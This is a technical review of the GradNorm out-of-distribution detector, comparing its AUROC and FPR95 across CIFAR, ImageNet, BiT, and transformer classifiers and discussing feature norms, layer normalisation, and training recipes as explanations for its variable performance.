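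The results from Hassan and colleagues help with the choice of network. They report an AUROC of 93.49% for GradNorm on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaged over six sets. Three of these, SVHN, Textures and Places365, are shared with OpenOOD v1.5. GradNorm must have averaged at least 87.0% on the shared sets, the figure if it scored 100% on the other three. For OpenOOD v1.5, assuming an AUROC of zero on MNIST gives an upper limit for the average on the shared sets.

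| Study | CIFAR-10 network | GradNorm's average AUROC on SVHN, Textures and Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 90.9 |
| Hassan and colleagues | DenseNet-101 | 92.4 |
| Hassan and colleagues | ResNet-18 | at least 87.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | at most 76.7 |

Using a ResNet-18 therefore doesn't by itself make GradNorm fail on CIFAR-10, although two networks called ResNet-18 can differ in details such as the first layer.

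A general mistake in the benchmark's code is unlikely, because *DAVIS* and OpenOOD v1.5 report nearly the same GradNorm average over SSB-hard and NINCO on the ImageNet ResNet-50 (73.0% and 72.96%). This agreement is a good check on both implementations if the two groups wrote their own code, and if they shared code, the code can't be the reason their CIFAR-10 results differ so much. An error limited to the CIFAR runs remains possible, but it would have to be specific to GradNorm, because MSP and energy work normally on the same networks.

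The remaining explanation is the trained network itself, particularly its feature norms, but this is conjecture. The output factor $V$ should still contain useful information on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, because it depends on confidence in much the same way as MSP, which reaches 90.73% there. But $V$ changes very little between confident outputs. With ten classes, suppose an ID image has a top probability of 0.99 and an OOD image has 0.90, with the rest shared equally among the other classes. MSP ranks them correctly. Their values of $V$ are 1.78 and 1.60, so GradNorm reverses the order if the OOD image's feature norm is 12% larger.

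If feature norms vary by more than that within each dataset and don't tend to be larger for ID images, their variation will outweigh that of $V$ and push the AUROC towards 50%. Hassan and colleagues report that ID images have larger average activations than OOD images in the networks they studied. The CIFAR-10 networks in OpenOOD v1.5 may lack this difference.

Results for ASH, another detector that depends on the sizes of the activations, give this idea some support. ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of only 78.49% on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, while a version of it reaches 96.02% on the ResNet-18 in *DAVIS*. The test sets differ and the versions of ASH may too, but a fault in the GradNorm code could not have lowered ASH's score.

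Neither study varied the training recipe while keeping everything else fixed, so it is unknown which part of the recipe is responsible. Computing $U$ and $V$ separately on OpenOOD's networks would test the explanation directly, and these networks are easy to reproduce because Zhang and colleagues published their configuration files. An AUROC for $U$ close to or below 50% would confirm the explanation, while a high one would suggest that the cause is in the code.

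The evidence for a contradiction on CIFAR-100 is weaker. GradNorm averaged 75.7% on the three shared sets in 2021, and an AUROC of 49% on MNIST would bring the four-set average down to OpenOOD's 69.14%. But the baselines improved, with MSP rising from an average of 68.5% on the shared sets in 2021 to 77.76% on OpenOOD's four sets. So the larger network probably helped the other scores but not GradNorm.

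### GradNorm beside current detectors

The re-runs in *DAVIS* give the most recent ranking on common networks. The table below shows ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 and CIFAR results for a ResNet-18. The far-OOD column gives FPR95 (with ID as the positive class), then AUROC, both averaged over the four sets from 2021 and OpenImage-O. The other columns give only AUROC. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and each CIFAR classifier is tested on six far-OOD sets.

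| Detector | ImageNet far-OOD | ImageNet near-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 24.76 / 94.71 | 81.4 | 96.13 | 88.70 |
| ASH-S | 25.93 / 94.27 | 78.8 | 96.02 | 87.47 |
| ReAct | 34.64 / 92.44 | 76.4 | 95.15 | 87.52 |
| DICE | 39.66 / 89.84 | 75.2 | 94.69 | 85.39 |
| GradNorm | 40.74 / 88.23 | 73.0 | 93.49 | 76.94 |
| ODIN | 54.01 / 87.70 | 75.6 | 95.16 | 84.78 |
| Energy | 59.14 / 86.99 | 75.9 | 94.14 | 83.18 |
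| MSP | 65.45 / 82.98 | 76.0 | 91.23 | 76.16 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.18 / 81.78 | 68.1 | 94.22 | 81.42 |

GradNorm ranks fifth of nine detectors on ImageNet far-OOD images and eighth in the other three columns. For the far-OOD test, Hassan and colleagues also list six more detectors with results taken from another paper, which puts GradNorm eighth of fifteen. SCALE's FPR95 is 16 points lower than GradNorm's, about the margin by which GradNorm beat energy in 2021.

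The CIFAR averages probably overstate how well all the detectors perform. They include resized LSUN images, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their benchmark because visible processing artefacts make them trivial to detect. GradNorm also trails energy on both CIFAR sets here, although it led on both in 2021. It is still weak on Places365, scoring 88.65% on the DenseNet-101 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, compared with 92.39% for energy.

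The four detectors above GradNorm on ImageNet far-OOD images all modify the last layer's inputs or weights and then compute the energy score. ReAct caps large activations, and DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to each class. SCALE multiplies the whole feature vector by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest activations}}.$$

ASH-S uses the same kind of factor but first sets the small activations to zero. If the top two activations count as the largest, $r$ is $10/7$, or about 1.43, for the features $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ and 1 for $(8, 2, 0, 0)$. Doubling the features leaves $r$ unchanged but doubles GradNorm's $U$, so SCALE's extra factor measures how the activity is distributed, not its total. None of these methods needs a gradient. Igoe and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that energy multiplied by a feature norm did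 better than GradNorm, and the newer detectors use the same two quantities more carefully.

DAVIS works one step earlier, when the network computes its features. Convolutional networks usually obtain each feature by averaging an activation map over all positions in the image, so a strong response in one place can give the same average as a weak response everywhere. One version of DAVIS adds a multiple of the map's standard deviation to that average. Combined with SCALE, this version has the best result in the same far-OOD test, with an FPR95 of 22.80% and an AUROC of 95.03%.

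Hassan and colleagues were promoting their own method, so some caution about their baseline results is reasonable. But GradNorm has no settings to tune at its default temperature, so poor tuning is less likely to have affected it than ASH or SCALE. Their near-OOD results for GradNorm on ImageNet also agree with OpenOOD's.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores, including GradNorm, on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. It uses statistical tests to identify groups of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. For OOD detection, it compares OOD images only with ID images that the classifier labels correctly. It also uses a measure based on how many errors remain as the detector rejects more inputs, rather than AUROC,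 so its rankings needn't match those above.

On VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, energy and the largest logit most often led for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the leaders were mainly CTM and fDBD, which use class averages and decision boundaries in feature space. The paper doesn't list GradNorm among the leading scores for this network, and on a fine-tuned transformer GradNorm reached a top group only once.

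## How the score behaves across architectures and training recipes

GradNorm's AUROC on CIFAR-10 differs by more than 30 points between studies, most likely because the trained networks differ. Huang and colleagues tested the score on several ImageNet networks, including DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Each table cell gives FPR95 (with in-distribution data as the positive class), then AUROC.

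| OOD set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 48.55 / 89.16 | 36.39 / 93.29 | 23.87 / 93.97 |
| SUN | 69.39 / 80.46 | 54.91 / 86.53 | 43.04 / 87.79 |
| Places | 71.42 / 80.11 | 59.98 / 84.29 | 53.92 / 83.04 |
| Textures | 68.51 / 78.69 | 53.87 / 85.07 | 43.16 / 87.48 |
| Average | 64.47 / 82.11 | 51.29 / 87.30 | 41.00 / 88.07 |

On the DenseNet, GradNorm's average FPR95 is about ten points lower than energy's, but its average AUROC is only 0.77 points higher, and energy has the better AUROC on Places. On the ResNetv2-101, GradNorm led by 16.33 points in FPR95 and 3.57 in AUROC. All three detectors have better averages on the DenseNet, but GradNorm's lead is smaller there because the baselines improve more than GradNorm does.

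### Larger networks

Huang and colleagues also ran GradNorm on five sizes of BiT-S, the Google model family that includes their main network. A name such as 101x3 means 101 layers and three times the usual number of channels. The weight and feature counts follow from the architectures. The last two columns are averages over the four OOD sets.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Features | FPR95 | AUROC |
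|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50x1 | 25.5 | 2,048 | 56.91 | 84.17 |
| 101x1 | 44.5 | 2,048 | 55.84 | 84.63 |
| 50x3 | 217 | 6,144 | 61.74 | 81.89 |
| 152x2 | 236 | 4,096 | 61.76 | 81.33 |
| 101x3 | 388 | 6,144 | 66.20 | 78.89 |

They suggest that overparameterisation, meaning more weights than the task needs, makes ID and OOD gradients harder to tell apart. The results do get worse as the number of weights grows, except for a small improvement between the two smallest networks. Width fits the results about as well as the number of weights does. Tripling the width raises FPR95 by 4.8 points at 50 layers and by 10.4 at 101. Going from 50 to 101 layers slightly improves the narrow network's results but worsens the wide one's.

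A comparison with another network makes the number of weights look less important. The ImageNet ResNet-50 that Hassan and colleagues used has about as many weights as the 50x1 and the same number of features. GradNorm's average FPR95 on it was 36.5% for the same four OOD sets, which is 20 points lower than on the 50x1 and twice the full range in the table. The two networks differ in how they normalise activations, in training and probably in image size. Some of the gap is not specific to GradNorm, since energy also did better on that ResNet-50 than on the 101x1.

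Huang and colleagues give no baselines for the other four sizes, so MSP and energy may also get worse on the wide networks, in which case the decline would not be specific to gradients.

The last-layer score depends on the network only through $h$ and $p$, so extra weights can hurt detection only by changing the features or the output. For example, a wide network could be very confident about nearly every image. $V$ would then barely vary, and the ranking would depend mostly on $U$, as it does at low temperatures. At half the normal temperature, the ResNetv2-101 had an FPR95 of 66.97% and an AUROC of 78.29%, almost the same as the 101x3 at the normal temperature.

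The match could be a coincidence. If overconfidence is the cause, a temperature above 1 should recover much of the lost performance on the 101x3. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be in the features.

### Reversed rankings on transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and exchanges information between these vectors in its layers. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and adds one extra vector, the class token, which collects information for the classifier. Swin-T exchanges information within small windows of the image and averages the final vectors over all positions.

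*GROOD* tests five detectors on ImageNet versions of both. The table adds the paper's ResNet-50 results for comparison and a column for GradNorm with its sign reversed. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 39.28 / 41.75 | 47.58 / 35.47 |
| GradNorm, sign reversed | 27.04 / 9.75 | 60.72 / 58.25 | 52.42 / 64.53 |
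| ASH | 78.17 / 95.10 | 53.21 / 51.56 | 46.47 / 44.64 |
| ReAct | 77.38 / 93.67 | 69.26 / 85.69 | 75.64 / 88.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 / 90.18 | 74.11 / 90.60 | 71.62 / 89.37 |

On both transformers GradNorm's AUROC is below 50%, so it tends to rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

Reversing the score's sign would raise the far-OOD AUROC to 58% on the ViT and 65% on the Swin-T, still about 25 to 32 points below nearest neighbours. The user would also have to know in advance which networks need the reversal, because on the ResNet-50 it would lower the far-OOD AUROC from above 90% to below 10%.

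*GROOD* follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, and its GradNorm results on the ResNets match that benchmark's to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. These are evidently the same measurements, so the agreement isn't a replication. The transformer results may also come from OpenOOD v1.5, and they use one set of trained weights per architecture. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, cite OpenOOD v1.5 for the broader idea that researchers have unintentionally tuned many post-hoc detectors to convolutional networks.

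Chance differences between checkpoints are unlikely to explain a drop of almost 50 points. *GROOD* also measured how much AUROC varies over the last 15 training epochs of a CIFAR-100 network. The standard deviation of GradNorm's AUROC was 0.72 points for near-OOD images, the highest of the five detectors in that comparison, and 0.62 for far-OOD images.

### What may go wrong in the feature norm

The other detectors' results in the table suggest that $U$ causes GradNorm's poor performance. ReAct, which relies on the energy score, works well on both transformers, so their outputs contain useful information. Nearest neighbours also works, and the usual version first scales every feature vector to the same length, which leaves only its direction. ASH depends on the sizes of the activations, as GradNorm does, and performs near chance or worse. If $V$ alone ranks ID images above OOD ones, GradNorm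 can hardly fall below 50% unless $U$ tends to be larger for OOD images. However, no published measurement of $V$ alone on these two transformers confirms that it ranks the images this way.

The step just before a transformer's classifier could cause this. Layer normalisation takes one vector of $D$ activations $a_i$, subtracts their mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$. It then applies a learned gain $g_i$ and shift $b_i$ to each feature:

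$$h_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - m}{s} + b_i$$

Before the gain and shift, the squares of the normalised values always add up to $D$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The L2 norm is therefore $\sqrt{D}$ for every image, however strongly the network responds. The L1 norm can still vary, as these vectors of four activations show:

| Activations | After normalisation | L2 norm | L1 norm |
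|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 1, −1, −3) | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | 2 | 3.58 |
| (6, 2, −2, −6) | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | 2 | 3.58 |
| (3, −1, −1, −1) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 | 3.46 |

Doubling the activations in the second row has no effect. Spreading the activity evenly over the features raises the L1 norm. On a convolutional network, $U$ can be large because the image strongly activates features the network has learned, but after layer normalisation $U$ would mostly measure how evenly the activity is spread.

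If a familiar object activates a few features strongly and an unfamiliar image activates many features weakly, the unfamiliar image has the larger $U$. Even a modest difference in $U$ can give the unfamiliar image the higher GradNorm score when the model is less confident about it. ViT-B/16 has 768 features. If their values follow a normal distribution, the L1 norm after normalisation is about 613. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones, it is about 543. Suppose the ID image has Laplace-distributed features and a top probability of 0.9, while the OOD image has normally distributed features and a top probability of 0.8, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. The GradNorm scores are then 976 for the ID image and 980 for the OOD image.

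This is only a hypothesis, and the learned gains complicate it. When the gains differ between features, the L2 norm depends on which features are active, so it is no longer the same for every image. The gains also allow the kind of feature rescaling that changes $U$ without changing any prediction.

Published work on feature norms doesn't settle the matter. *Mahalanobis++* reports that existing models conflict with the assumptions of norm-based detectors, which is consistent with the failure of $U$ in general. But its remedy for the Mahalanobis score is to scale feature vectors to the same length, which can only help where the lengths differ between images. If this scaling helped on a layer-normalised network, that would be evidence against a nearly constant L2 norm there.

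The explanation is different for Swin-T because it averages over positions after layer normalisation. Identical vectors keep their norm when averaged, but $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ average to zero, so the norm also measures how similar the positions are. A close-up of woven fabric looks much the same everywhere and might keep a large norm, while a photograph of a dog on a lawn has different vectors for the dog and the grass. This could contribute to Swin-T's very low far-OOD result, since Textures is one of the three far-OOD sets, but checking this would require separate results for each set.

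Measuring the L1 and L2 norms of $h$ for ID and OOD images on both transformers would test these ideas directly, as would scoring the same images with $V$ alone. If $V$ alone gave a normal AUROC, the feature factor would be the cause of the failure, but this result would not show whether layer normalisation is what makes that factor fail.

### The training recipe as a second suspect

The ResNet-50 and the transformers differ in training recipe as well as architecture. *GROOD* takes all three from the TorchVision library, whose ViT-B/16 and Swin-T were trained with MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing. MixUp blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between their classes in proportion to area. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes.

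Cross-entropy training on ordinary labels encourages in-distribution images to have larger features, and label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix could all weaken this tendency. With label smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$, and a longer feature vector that pushed the gap beyond this would raise the loss. MixUp and CutMix also train the network to give less extreme outputs on blended images.

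To isolate the effect of the training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained only on ImageNet but with different recipes. They used eight OOD sets, including NINCO, Textures and two sets of small greyscale images. GradNorm was among the weaker detectors, and it performed best or nearly best with the original ResNet-50 recipe. They plot its results for individual networks but don't list the values, so it is hard to say exactly how much its performance declined under each recipe.

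Krumpl and colleagues also treated GradNorm as having no settings to adjust. For detectors with adjustable settings, such as ReAct and SCALE, they chose new values using a validation set of ID and OOD images. Adjusting GradNorm's temperature in the same way might have improved its results on some of the 56 networks.

The averages over all 21 detectors show which recipes cause trouble in general:

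| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC of the 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |
| SimCLRv2 | 74.96 | 87.99 |
| DINO | 75.32 | 87.46 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 |

The ordinary-training row comes from a series of adversarially trained networks, with the adversarial strength set to zero. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. It produces the most accurate classifier in the table but the lowest mean AUROC. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of the same image and keeps its label, improves accuracy without this drop in AUROC, so the drop isn't due to augmentation or higher accuracy as such.

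Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at four of the networks. These are FPR95 values with iNaturalist as the OOD set, where random scores would give 95%:

| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

Neither detector is GradNorm, but the first uses the output and the second depends on the pattern of activations. GradNorm uses both, so the results suggest that both can deteriorate as sources of information. On the original network, Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD images had lower and more variable activations than ID images, and this pattern changed progressively across the other three recipes.

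The average feature norm on ImageNet images also shrank from one recipe to the next, but a uniform reduction wouldn't harm GradNorm. GradNorm becomes less accurate only if the gap between ID and OOD images shrinks relative to the variation within each group, or reverses. The norm measurements cover only ID images, so they can't show whether either happened.

The comparison also does not isolate label smoothing, which appears only as part of TorchVision 2. That network's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, is 41 percentage points. Since its accuracy is 81%, a gap that large must come mainly from too little confidence, which puts its average top probability at about 40%. If the other classes shared the rest equally, $V$ would be 0.8, far below its maximum of 1.998. Saturation, which may affect the wide BiT networks, is therefore unlikely here, and raising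 the temperature would be the wrong remedy.

SimCLRv2, DINO and SupCon first train the feature extractor by comparing images, then train only the last layer to classify them. SimCLRv2 and DINO learn features without labels, whereas SupCon uses labels to decide which images belong together. Their mean AUROCs range from 79% to 88%, so this kind of pretraining has no uniform effect. GradNorm calls for particular caution here because cross-entropy training never shapes these networks' features, so the argument that it makes ID features larger doesn't apply.

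Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in AUROC came from the detector, the network, and the interaction between them. The choice of detector accounted for 7% and the choice of network for 10%. The interaction accounted for another 21%, because particular detectors did unusually well or badly on particular networks. A detector's average rank is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a given classifier. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle.

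Their four ViT-B/16 networks could help show whether architecture or training recipe reverses GradNorm's ranking, because they share an architecture but were trained differently (AugReg, masked autoencoding, DeiT and sharpness-aware minimisation). Detectors based on distances or feature statistics still worked fairly well on these networks, while those that reshape activations got much worse. The discussion doesn't cover GradNorm separately. The architecture is the more likely cause if the ranking is reversed on all four, whereas a normal ranking on the networks trained with milder augmentation would suggest the recipe.

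### Checking a network with ID data alone

A user who has only ID images can still find out what GradNorm mainly measures on a particular network. The check needs a few thousand images that the network didn't train on:

1. Record $U$, $V$ and the L2 norm of $h$ for each image.
2. Compare the standard deviations of $\log U$ and $\log V$. At $T = 1$ the logarithm of the score is their sum, so the factor with the larger spread has more influence on the ranking. With values of 0.15 and 0.02, for example, GradNorm would be little more than a feature norm on these images.
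3. Look at the L2 norm. If it is almost constant while $U$ varies, $U$ measures how evenly the activity is spread.
4. Cut the images into pieces, shuffle them and compute $U$ again. If the shuffled images usually have larger norms than the intact ones, the feature factor may be working in the wrong direction.

The last step uses the same jigsaw images that the block selection method uses in place of OOD data. The results can be misleading in either direction, because a shuffled image of a dog still has the colours and textures of a dog. A transformer may also react less to shuffling than a convolutional network does, particularly if the cuts follow the borders of its patches.

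*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses training data to measure neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to group the features of each class tightly around their average and to space the class averages evenly. It uses eight measures of collapse, some of which compare the spread within classes with the spread between them. Stronger collapse favours detectors that use class averages or decision boundaries, while weaker collapse favours gradient-based scores and those that model the overall shape of the feature distribution. This makes sense for GradNorm, which depends on the direction of $h$ only through the output and so can't benefit directly from tightly grouped classes.

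A set of simple statistical models uses the eight measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network. Fitted on VGG-13 networks, the models were then used to choose detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on each shortlist came closer to the best one available than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55 to 80%. Choosing detectors for a new network requires no OOD data, but fitting the models requires OOD results from earlier networks. Both architectures are convolutional, so the test doesn't show that the predictions would carry over to a transformer.

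GradNorm's AUROC depends on the OOD images, so none of these checks can establish it or even show whether it is above 50%. Suppose nearly all ID images have a $U$ between 90 and 110 and about the same $V$. OOD images with a similar $V$ would be easy to detect if their $U$ were 60, but would all be accepted as ID if it were 150. The ID measurements and the threshold, set to accept 95% of ID images, would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires at least a small sample of the OOD images the classifier is likely to receive.
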